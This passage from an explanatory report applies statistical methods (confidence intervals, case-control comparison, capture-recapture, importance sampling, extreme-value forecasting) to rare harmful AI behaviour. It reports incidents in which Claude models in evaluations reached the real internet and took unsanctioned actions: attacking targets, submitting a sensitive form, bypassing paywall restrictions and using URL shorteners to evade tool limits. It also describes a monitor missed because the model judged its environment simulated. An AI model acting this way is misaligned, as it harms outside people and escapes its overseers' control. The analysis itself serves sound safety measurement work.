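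The interval also depends on independence, which a log, unlike a random sample, does not provide. Incidents tend to come in clusters. One user may find a jailbreak and use it fifty times. A fault in a test environment may affect every run in it, and a flaw in one version of a model may appear wherever that version is in use. If separate causes arise at an average of $\lambda$ per period and each produces $M$ incidents, then

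$$\text{mean}=\lambda\,\mathbb{E}[M],\qquad \text{variance}=\lambda\,\mathbb{E}[M^2].$$

For a Poisson count, the variance equals the mean. If every cause produces five incidents, the variance is five times the mean, and the interval should be more than twice as wide as the Poisson interval.

The right count of Anthropic's incidents depends on what one treats as independent. Seven runs make up the four incidents, because four runs of the same evaluation attacked the same target. All seven took place in evaluations that one outside partner had built, and in each a misconfiguration had left internet access open.

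| Unit treated as independent | Count | Exact 95% interval for the average | Upper end divided by lower end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runs | 7 | 2.8 to 14.4 | 5 |
| Incidents | 4 | 1.1 to 10.2 | 9 |
| Evaluation partners | 1 | 0.03 to 5.6 | 220 |

Counting runs gives the narrowest interval but is the hardest choice to defend, because the four runs against one target clearly had a common cause. The last row is the relevant one for forecasting how often a partner will supply a faulty environment, but it provides almost no information.

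### Anthropic's reports from September and October 2026

Anthropic first reviewed 141,006 runs of cybersecurity evaluations in which it believed Claude could have reached the internet. It found three incidents involving six runs, or about 4.3 runs per 100,000. But the AI agent it used to find the relevant transcripts missed a set of runs that also had internet access, including one with a fourth incident. Anthropic came across the fourth incident while assembling transcripts for METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models and had agreed to investigate.

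Anthropic then widened the search to the roughly 481 million transcripts mentioned at the start. These included training environments, logs of subagents (copies of a model that work on parts of a larger task), and many evaluations unrelated to cybersecurity. Anthropic first searched for signs of internet access, such as public IP addresses, and Claude then reviewed the transcripts that had them. This search found the same four incidents and no others of similar or greater severity.

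Dividing seven runs by 481 million transcripts gives about 1.5 per 100 million, which is about 2,900 times lower than the figure from the first search. The figure is lower because the second denominator is full of transcripts in which such an incident could hardly have happened, and because a single run with subagents can contribute several transcripts to it, not because the models became safer between the two searches. A more informative denominator would be the number of runs in which Claude had a hacking task and was told that it had no internet access when it did.

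The wide search found all four known incidents again, which is some evidence that it had good recall, but four is a small number. A search with only a 47% chance of catching each incident, independently of the others, would still catch all four about 5% of the time. Anthropic also designed the search after it knew about the four, so recall could be lower for unknown incidents of a different kind.

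In October, Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) described less severe behaviour in four categories. Claude exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form on a real website, bypassed restrictions to reach data that required a token or a fee, and used URL-shortening services to get around limits in its tool for fetching web pages. Anthropic presents these as examples and refers to the cases it has "identified to date".

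Dividing these cases by the number of transcripts searched would give the rate of *identified* cases, which is again $pq$. Comparing the categories would be no more reliable, because $q$ probably differs between them. A simple text search can find the address of a URL-shortening service, but somebody has to understand the context to recognise that a form was sensitive and that Claude should not have submitted it.

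Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) examines a test in which the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, asked Claude Mythos 5 to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. AISI had deliberately enabled internet access, and the safeguards that Anthropic ships with its general-release models were off. In 9 of the 43 runs, the model took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organisations.

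Both numbers here refer to the same set of runs, so we can calculate a rate of 21%, with an exact 95% interval from 10% to 36%. This is almost 5,000 times the 4.3 per 100,000 from Anthropic's first search, which covered a different population. The 21% applies to one model on one evaluation under AISI's conditions, and the interval treats the runs as independent trials of that evaluation. We can't infer from this rate how often Mythos 5 would do such things for ordinary users.

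A search that finds nothing needs the same care. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes automated monitors that the company ran over transcripts from recent internal evaluations. Among runs inside its own sandbox software, which is meant to wall a model off from outside systems, the monitors found no case of a model breaking through the boundary to reach something it shouldn't. The rule of three does not apply directly, because a monitor can overlook a positive. If it searches $n$ transcripts, has recall $r$ and finds nothing, the 95% upper bound on the rate is

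$$p\approx\frac{3}{nr}.$$

For 10 million transcripts, the upper bound is about 4 positives if the search's recall is 80%, and 300 if it is 1%. As with labels on flagged transcripts alone, the conclusion depends on recall, which the search itself cannot measure.

The strongest case for incident logs is that they can reveal things that a random sample small enough to review would almost certainly miss. A random 5,000 of the 481 million transcripts would have had less than a 0.01% chance of including any of the seven runs. Yet even one of those runs was enough to expose a gap in Anthropic's testing, which had never included a cybersecurity exercise with mixed signals about whether it was a simulation and no intended solution within its scope. Anthropic has since added one. Doctors use case reports in the same way, to establish that something can happen and to work out how.

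Case reports can also change as people study them. In July, Anthropic described the first three incidents as closer to operational failures, because Claude kept calling the internet a simulation in its written reasoning. After further analysis, Anthropic concluded in September that Claude had been reckless and biased in how it read the evidence. Anyone keeping a log of incidents by cause would have had to move all three to a different category.

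### Comparing logged cases with random transcripts

A safety team may be able to estimate slopes from an incident log, but not the intercept. Epidemiologists study rare diseases with *case-control studies*, which compare people who have the disease (the cases) with a sample of people who do not (the controls). A safety team can use its logged incidents as cases and random transcripts from the same month as controls.

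With the invented numbers, 60% of all positives involve tools. If people are equally likely to notice harm with and without tools, a typical log of 40 cases will contain 24 with tools and 16 without. The team then draws 160 random transcripts, four per case, which is within the range that King and Zeng recommend. About 32 of them will involve tools and 128 will not. The odds ratio is

$$\frac{24/16}{32/128}=\frac{1.5}{0.25}=6,$$

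which is the correct value. The standard error of its logarithm is

$$\sqrt{\frac1{24}+\frac1{16}+\frac1{32}+\frac1{128}}\approx0.38,$$

so the 95% interval runs from about 2.9 to 12.6. Using 4,000 controls would lower the standard error only to 0.33, because the 40 cases contribute almost all of the remaining variance.

This is the closest fit among the ways a safety team could use downsampling theory to study harm, because the positives are known, the negatives are plentiful, and the target is a slope. It also requires little new labelling, since the investigation has already labelled the cases and the team can treat the random controls as negatives without reading them. If software records which transcripts used tools, the comparison needs none of the 5,000 labels. A design like Park and Lee's, which also labels some of the unconfirmed records, would add little at this rate because those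 labels would find almost no further positives.

The method fails if noticing depends on the feature under study. Write $p_1$ and $q_1$ for the rate of harm and the chance of noticing it in transcripts with tools, and $p_0$ and $q_0$ for the same quantities without. The comparison then estimates

$$\frac{p_1}{p_0}\times\frac{q_1}{q_0}.$$

The first factor is 6 in the example, and the second is an error that no number of extra cases or controls will reduce. Here are three logs that the same 1,000 positives could produce on average:

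| Chance of noticing harm with tools | Chance of noticing harm without tools | Logged cases with and without tools | Estimated odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4% | 4% | 24 and 16 | 6 |
| 10% | 2% | 60 and 8 | 30 |
| 1% | 6% | 6 and 24 | 1 |

In the last row, the association disappears. This could happen if harm without tools occurred in a chat, where users see it and complain, while harm with tools occurred in files that nobody opened. The formula also lets the team judge how easily differences in detection could produce a finding. If tool use had no real effect, people would have to be six times as likely to notice harm involving tools to produce an odds ratio of 6. The team may know enough about its monitors to say whether that is plausible.

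Two examples from Anthropic show that whether an incident is noticed can depend on its features. Anthropic's wide search passed on only transcripts with signs of internet access, so every incident it could find had such signs. Comparing those incidents with random transcripts would make internet access look like a necessary condition for severe misbehaviour, whether or not it is one. Anthropic also tested newer monitors that read a model's written reasoning. They would have caught the other incidents but missed the one involving Mythos 5, which Anthropic found the most concerning, because the model's reasoning led the monitors to treat the environment as simulated. A log of only the incidents these monitors caught would understate how often harm occurs alongside this kind of reasoning.

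The choice of controls can cause the same error. If only the company's chat app has a button for reporting harm, controls drawn from all traffic will include transcripts from other products that could never have entered the log. Drawing controls only from the chat app avoids this, but the result then applies only there. Clustering can also distort the odds ratio. If 20 of the 40 cases came from one user who always worked with tools, the ratio would largely reflect that user's habits.

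### Comparing two logs

A team with two incident logs can try to estimate how many incidents are in neither log. Biologists developed the method, called *capture-recapture*, to count animals. They catch and mark some, release them, and later check what share of a second catch has marks.

Suppose that user complaints brought 40 of last month's harmful transcripts to the invented company's attention, automatic alerts brought 30, and 6 appear in both logs. Complaints therefore caught 6 of the 30 cases in the alert log, or 20%. If they caught 20% of all positives too, the total is 40/0.2 = 200. In general, for logs of $n_1$ and $n_2$ cases with $m$ shared,

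$$\hat T=\frac{n_1n_2}{m}=\frac{40\times30}{6}=200 .$$

The two logs contain 64 different cases between them, so the estimate implies another 136 that nobody noticed. The estimate is imprecise because it depends on the number of cases that appear in both logs, which is only six. Treating the overlap as a Poisson count gives a rough 95% interval from 90 to 550.

But the invented month had 1,000 positives, well outside that interval. The method assumes that appearing in one log does not change a case's chance of appearing in the other. If that had been true here, the logs would have shared about 1.2 cases on average ($1{,}000\times0.04\times0.03$). They shared 6, about five times as many, which made the estimate about five times too small.

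This could happen if 200 of the positives were conspicuous, for instance because the system openly threatened a user, and the other 800 were too subtle for users or monitors to recognise. Complaints caught 20% of the conspicuous cases, alerts caught 15%, and both caught 3%, or 6 cases, which is exactly the overlap expected if complaints and alerts were independent. The method correctly counted the cases that people and monitors were able to notice, but missed the other 800.

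Dependence between logs can also make capture-recapture overestimate the total. Anthropic has deployed a classifier that watches for attempts to escape a test environment. When it detects one, it blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a person. A blocked attempt cannot hurt anyone outside, so nobody outside will report it. The alert log and a log of outside complaints would then hardly overlap, which would inflate the estimate. If the invented logs had shared one case instead of six, the estimate would have been 1,200, and with no shared cases it would have been infinite.

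With three or more logs, statisticians can model some of the dependence between them, but they still have to assume something about the cases that appear in none. Logs are most plausibly independent when different people compile them by different methods. Anthropic's two searches were less independent, since Anthropic already knew of all four incidents when it designed the second. The first search found three incidents and the second found those three and one more. The formula therefore gives a total of 3 × 4 / 3 = 4, but this is weak evidence that no incidents are missing. Anthropic agreed to share transcripts from outside the period in which the incidents occurred, so METR's investigation could provide a better comparison if METR searches with its own methods.

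### Laws that require incident reports

New laws will make some logs more complete. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires developers of the most advanced models to report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days. Starting in January 2027, New York's RAISE Act will require large developers to do so within 72 hours. Each law sets a common deadline and a written definition for the companies it covers, and gives someone outside the company a list of incidents. That should make it harder for companies to keep known incidents private.

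The reports will cover only serious cases. California's definition centres on deaths, injuries and catastrophic risk, so the false tip in Philadelphia and most of the other behaviour in Anthropic's report of October 9 would probably fall outside it.

Neither law requires a company to say how many transcripts its systems produced or how many it searched, so the reports lack a denominator for calculating a rate. Companies can report only the incidents they notice. If two companies had equally dangerous models and one searched ten times as many transcripts, that company would probably file more reports and look worse. California also accepts reports from the public, which the state can compare with the companies' reports. The two sets would not be independent, though, because the public often learns of an incident from the company, as the Philadelphia police did.

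## Experiments that make a model produce its rare outputs

A log records what a model did on one occasion. A developer who still has the model can repeat a request as many times as the computing budget allows. Language models usually pick each token (a word or piece of a word) at random from weighted options, so a request the model once refused may get a harmful answer on another attempt.

For a query $c$, let $Q(c)$ be the probability that the model's output is harmful. A team can estimate $Q(c)$ even if its logs contain no harmful outputs.

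### The same query 10,000 times

Angell and colleagues gave five open models 313 harmful requests from StrongREJECT, a safety benchmark, without any jailbreak. For each request, they first generated one "greedy" answer, in which the model always picks the most probable next token. They then sampled 10,000 random outputs per request and used an automatic judge to identify the harmful ones.

| Model | Queries with a harmful greedy answer | Queries with at least one harmful output in 10,000 |
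|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

Repeated sampling can also change which model looks safer. With few samples per query, Llama-3.1-8B gave harmful answers to fewer queries than Qwen2.5-7B, but beyond about 1,000 samples per query, it gave harmful answers to more queries than Qwen2.5-7B.

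The last column is sensitive to the judge's mistakes. If the judge wrongly flagged 1 harmless output in 10,000 at random, about 63% of queries with only harmless outputs would appear to have produced harm. The Olmo result is reassuring because the judge flagged nothing for 82% of the queries, but the judge's false positive rate may be higher on other models' outputs.

Brute force also requires many outputs. The experiment needed 3.13 million per model, and even 10,000 outputs for a query with a 1 in 10,000 chance of harm contain only one harmful output on average.

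### Sampling from an altered model

*Importance sampling* can reduce the cost. Marchant and Rubinstein used it to choose items from a fixed pool, but a developer can also use it to generate new ones. The developer makes an altered copy of the model that misbehaves more often, draws $k$ outputs $x_1,\dots,x_k$ from the copy, and corrects for the alteration:

$$\hat Q(c)=\frac1k\sum_{i=1}^{k}\frac{p(x_i\mid c)}{q(x_i\mid c)}\,h(x_i).$$

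Here $p$ is the probability of an output under the original model, $q$ is its probability under the altered copy, and $h$ is 1 if the output is harmful and 0 otherwise. Each model computes a probability for every token it might produce next, so $p$ and $q$ can be calculated by multiplying the probabilities of the tokens in the output. The estimate is unbiased as long as the copy can produce every harmful output that the original can.

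Suppose a query has a 1 in 10,000 chance of producing a harmful output. The altered copy makes every harmful output 5,000 times as likely, so half of its outputs are harmful, and each harmful output has a weight of 1/5,000. If 250 of 500 outputs from the copy are harmful, the estimate is 250/500 × 1/5,000, or 1 in 10,000, with a relative standard error of about 4.5%. Plain sampling would need about 5 million outputs to be as precise.

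Gains in practice are much smaller, because no alteration makes all harmful outputs more likely by the same factor. Angell and colleagues needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples than brute force. They made an altered copy of each model by shifting its internal activity, without retraining it. A stronger shift produces more harmful outputs but makes the copy less like the original, which makes the weights more uneven. To limit this, they could blend the copy with the original or let the original finish an output that the copy had begun. They used a tenth of the queries to choose the settings for each model.

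With 1,000 samples per query, the estimates generally agreed with brute-force estimates from 10,000 samples. The method also worked for sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) and hallucination, each of which Angell and colleagues tested with 20 harmless but leading queries. It was at least as accurate as plain sampling at every sample size, and its advantage was largest where the behaviour was rarest.

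Angell and colleagues report that 500 samples are enough to estimate probabilities of around 1 in 10,000, but their benchmark, 10,000 brute-force samples per query, is too coarse to confirm this. If a query's true probability of producing a harmful output is 1 in 10,000, brute force has a 37% chance of finding none. They left out queries for which brute force found none, so every remaining brute-force estimate was at least 1 in 10,000, even if the true probability was far lower. The evidence is good for probabilities of about 1 in 1,000 or more, but weak below that.

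### Comparison with downsampling

Importance sampling and downsampling both sample unequally and then correct for it. A kept negative counts $1/\alpha$ times, and an output from the altered model counts $p/q$ times. The modeller knows $\alpha$, and the developer can compute $p/q$ from the two models, so both can recover a rate.

The number of positives in the original data limits a downsample's precision. If the invented month has 1,000 harmful transcripts, a downsample can include at most 1,000. An altered model, by contrast, can keep producing harmful outputs for as long as the developer pays for computing.

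The ideal altered model would produce only harmful outputs, in the same proportions as the original model. Every weight would equal $Q(c)$, so a single output would give the exact answer. But building such a model would require knowing $Q(c)$, much as keeping every positive requires knowing every label.

### Harm that the altered model rarely produces

Suppose that, for the query with a 1 in 10,000 chance of harm, half of that chance comes from outputs that comply at once and half from outputs that warn and then comply. The altered copy complies at once 50% of the time but warns and then complies only 0.1% of the time. In 500 samples, there is a 61% chance that no output warns and then complies. The estimate is then about 0.5 in 10,000, half the true value, with an apparent standard error of only about 4.5%. If one such output does appear, it has 500 times the weight of an output that complies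 at once, and the estimate jumps to about 1.5 in 10,000. The safety team has the same problem with positives that its screen misses.

Long outputs make the weights more uneven, since the ratio $p/q$ is a product over all the tokens. If the two models' probabilities differ by 5% per token, always in the same direction, the ratio changes by a factor of about 17,000 over 200 tokens.

Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, address both problems by training the altered copy. The training rewards the copy for producing the event and penalises it for departing from the original, with a penalty that adapts as the weights become more or less stable. They tested the method on two small models, GPT-2 Small and Gemma-2, using more than 300 events whose true probabilities they could estimate independently. For events defined by the presence of particular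 tokens, with probabilities between 1 in 10 million and 1 in a billion, the method was on average over 800 times as efficient as plain sampling, with the computation for training included. The estimates were still rough, since for events rarer than 1 in 10 million on GPT-2, 95% of runs with 128 samples came within a factor of about 16 of the truth.

Yang and colleagues also tried the method proposed in *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (Dorman, Gillman and colleagues, 2026), which looks for rare outputs by repeatedly modifying existing ones. The method found no examples of events rarer than about 1 in 100,000.

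Another approach samples only from the original model. In *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026) generate many outputs in parallel and pause at intervals to sort the unfinished ones into groups. They then copy outputs in sparse groups and drop some from crowded ones, adjusting the weights so that each group's total weight stays the same. More computation then goes to unusual unfinished outputs that may lead to harm, and the estimate stays unbiased.

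They compared this with Angell and colleagues' method on three kinds of harmful request to Llama-3.1-8B, using 1,024 samples per run and averaging five runs. The older method's averages differed from brute-force values by 31%, 44% and 129%, and the new method's by 14%, 16% and 26%. But the harmful outputs were common enough for plain sampling to work well, with probabilities of 2.6%, 3.8% and 0.25%. Five plain-sampling runs of the same size would have given averages with standard errors of about 9%, 7% and 28%. For an event with a probability of about 1 in 80,000 in a small story-writing model, the best version of the new method needed about half as many samples as plain sampling.

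Sampling from the original model has a clearer advantage if the definition of harm changes later. Liu and colleagues lowered the score at which a story counted as toxic, which made toxic stories about 6.6 times as common, and reused the old samples. Angell and colleagues' method then underestimated the new probability by 58%, because its altered model was specialised for the old kind of harm. Most versions of Liu and colleagues' method were within about 2%.

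In *Predicting rare LLM failures with 30× fewer rollouts*, Pernice and Aranguri don't use weights. They blend a model with a version that has weaker safeguards, measure how often each blend complies with a harmful request, and extend the trend to the original model. The logarithm of the compliance rate fell roughly in a straight line as the blends got closer to the original model. If three evenly spaced blends complied 10%, 1% and 0.1% of the time, the forecast for the next would be 0.01%.

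Pernice and Aranguri tested this on requests that the model Qwen 3 4B had refused 100 times out of 100. The method predicted which of these requests the model would comply with at least once in 100,000 attempts. Plain sampling needed up to 30 times as many outputs to predict this equally well. The test measured how well the method ranked the requests, so it would not reveal an error that made every estimate ten times too low. Importance sampling did worse, but Pernice and Aranguri sampled from the fully weakened version of the model, without the blending and tuning that Angell and colleagues had used.

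### From single queries to a rate

The rate the safety team wants is the average of $Q(c)$ over the queries that users send. The same average can arise in very different ways. Suppose the team reruns 5,000 random queries from last month.

| How a rate of 1 in 10,000 arises | Relative standard error, one output per query | Relative standard error, $Q(c)$ known exactly for each sampled query |
|---|---|---|
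| Every query has a 1 in 10,000 chance of harm | 141% | 0% |
| 1% of queries have a 1 in 100 chance | 141% | 14% |
| 1 in 10,000 queries always leads to harm | 141% | 141% |

Even a perfect method for estimating $Q(c)$ does not help in the last row, because the sample will probably contain none of the dangerous queries.

Sampling each query repeatedly is also a poor way to estimate the rate. With $n$ random queries and $k$ outputs for each, the variance is

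$$\frac1n\left(\operatorname{Var}[Q]+\frac{\mathbb{E}[Q(1-Q)]}{k}\right).$$

If the total number of outputs $nk$ is fixed and every output takes the same compute, one output per query gives the lowest variance. When Broadwater and Broadwater increased the number of outputs per prompt from 5 to 150, the unsafe share hardly changed.

Repeated samples are better used to find dangerous queries, as Broadwater and Broadwater's classifier did. For Qwen, choosing the prompts most similar to ones that had already failed worked almost as well. Those prompts had 2.40 times the average rate of hidden failures, compared with 2.54 times for the classifier's, so a team may not need to train a classifier.

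### Forecasting the worst query at deployment

A company may care less about the average than about the most dangerous query among the millions it will receive. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, forecast how high $Q(c)$ will climb as the number of queries grows. They convert each query's probability into a score,

$$\psi=-\ln(-\ln Q),$$

because extreme-value theory, the statistics of maxima, suggests that the highest scores should rise in a straight line with the logarithm of the number of queries. They fit the line to the ten highest scores in a small test and extend it.

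As an invented example, suppose that the most dangerous 1 in 100 queries each have at least a 1 in 10⁸ chance of producing a harmful output, and the most dangerous 1 in 1,000 each have at least a 1 in 10⁴ chance. The exponent halves from 8 to 4 when the queries are ten times rarer. The forecast assumes that it halves again with each further tenfold step, which gives a 1 in 100 chance for the worst query in 10,000 and a 1 in 10 chance for the worst in 100,000. A test of 1,000 queries could therefore find no harmful outputs even though a deployment of 100,000 queries could include one that produces them about 1 time in 10.

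Jones and colleagues tested the method on model-written requests for instructions about 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They used 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast the worst result among 10,000 to 90,000. The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude (a factor of about 50), compared with 2.4 (a factor of about 250) for a simpler method that fits a log-normal curve to all the queries. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the truth 72% of the time. They were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for the simpler method.

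They also forecast the chance of at least one harmful output when the model answers every query once. When they started from 1,000 queries, the average error was 1.3 orders of magnitude, or a factor of 20. That chance matters when a harm is so severe that a single case is unacceptable. But it is of little use to the safety team, because a month with about 1,000 expected positives is practically certain to contain at least one.

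Most of these tests measured the probability of one fixed harmful text, because the model can compute that without generating anything. The true chance of harm is higher, since many other texts would be just as dangerous. In a smaller test, Jones and colleagues repeatedly sampled outputs from Claude 3.5 Haiku and searched them for keywords. The average error fell to 0.17 on a log10 scale, or a factor of about 1.5. Importance sampling could reduce the computation such tests need.

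The forecasts assume that deployment brings the same mix of queries as the test, only more of them. An attacker who learns from earlier failures would violate this assumption. Jones and colleagues checked the forecasts over increases of at most a thousandfold in the number of queries.

### Scoring estimates of rare probabilities

The usual error measures can mislead when used to choose among these methods. Mean squared error favours estimates that are too low, as it did when the safety team labelled only flagged transcripts. On a logarithmic scale, a tenfold overestimate and a tenfold underestimate count as equally large errors, but the error is infinite whenever a method returns zero.

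Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, propose a score with an adjustable penalty. If the true probability is $q$ and the estimate is $\hat q$, the loss is

$$q^{\,a-2}\int_q^{\hat q}\frac{t-q}{(t+\varepsilon)^{a}}\,dt .$$

The small constant $\varepsilon$ keeps the loss finite when the estimate is zero. The factor in front makes a given relative error produce about the same loss whether the event has a probability of 1 in 100,000 or 1 in a billion. The exponent $a$ sets how heavily the loss penalizes underestimates relative to overestimates. At $a=0$ the loss is squared error, and a tenfold overestimate produces 100 times the loss of a tenfold underestimate. At $a=1.5$ the two losses are about equal, and at $a=2$ the underestimate produces nearly five times the loss of the overestimate.

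The rule is *proper* for any value of $a$, which means that forecasters do best by reporting the probability they believe. A team that worries about underestimates can therefore choose a high $a$ without encouraging forecasters to inflate their estimates.

Parulekar and Liu applied it to a problem from *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2024), an early comparison of methods in this field. Wu and Hilton gave very small models random inputs and asked how often a particular token would be the model's top choice. They obtained reference answers by running the models on about 4.3 billion inputs. ARC, the organisation behind Wu and Hilton's work, presents such estimates in its summary, *Low Probability Estimation in Language Models*, as a possible tool against worst-case behaviour, including deceptive alignment, in which a model only appears to share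 its developers' goals.

The ranking of methods depended on the penalty. Parulekar and Liu's method, which moves towards the rare event through a series of easier thresholds, had less bias. At $a=1.5$, it performed better than one of Wu and Hilton's methods on two of the three models and tied on the third. At $a=2$, the older method performed better because it tended to overestimate. The three models had one to four layers, so the comparison does not show which method would work better on a modern system. A safety team also cannot score its own estimate this way, because computing the loss requires the true probability.

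### Judges, wording and access

None of these experiments could use human labels for every output, so they estimate how often the model produces outputs that an automatic judge flags. Importance sampling can magnify the judge's mistakes. Suppose the altered copy refuses half the time and the original almost always refuses. Each refusal then has a weight of about 2. If the judge wrongly marks one refusal among 500 samples as harmful, that mistake adds 0.4% to the estimate, which is forty times a true probability of 1 in 10,000. One of the researchers checked 200 of Broadwater and Broadwater's outputs and considered 104 of them acceptable, but the judge had marked 17 of those 104 as failures.

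The estimates also depend on how a query is worded. Angell and colleagues had another model write 25 ordinary rewordings of each of 309 requests, and some changed the probability of a harmful response by several orders of magnitude. For Phi-4, the estimated probability was about 1 in a million for one question about spreading xenophobia and 19% for its most harmful rewording. A low estimate for one wording is therefore weak evidence that the model will respond safely to users who ask the same thing in their own words.

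Even accurate estimates for every benchmark query would not give a deployment rate, because the benchmark doesn't measure how often users make such requests. For example, if these requests made up 1 in 1,000 of all queries and the model answered them harmfully 10% of the time, they would lead to harmful answers to 1 in 10,000 queries overall. A developer could instead rerun a random sample of real conversations. Angell and colleagues say that estimating frequencies for harmless queries as they occur "in the wild" would be extremely valuable, but they tested only fixed sets of single-turn queries on models that do not write out their reasoning before answering. Longer conversations would also require a simulated user, and the weights would multiply across turns.

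Importance sampling requires an altered copy of the model and the probabilities that the original and the copy assign to each output. Developers have these for their own models, but outside auditors usually do not. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) offers a method that needs only the ability to send prompts and read responses. The method generates prompts from random numbers, keeps those with the most extreme responses, creates variations on them, and repeats. If each round kept a tenth of the prompts, responses as extreme as those left after three rounds would have a probability of about 1 in 1,000.

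Eshra and colleagues used the method on ten open models and on GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, with as few as 200 evaluations. They measured wasteful behaviour, such as extremely long answers, not dangerous behaviour. The prompts are strings of tokens selected partly by using a separate model's vocabulary, and changing that model changes the estimated probabilities. They therefore describe the results as "controlled reference measures, not as estimates of deployment prevalence".
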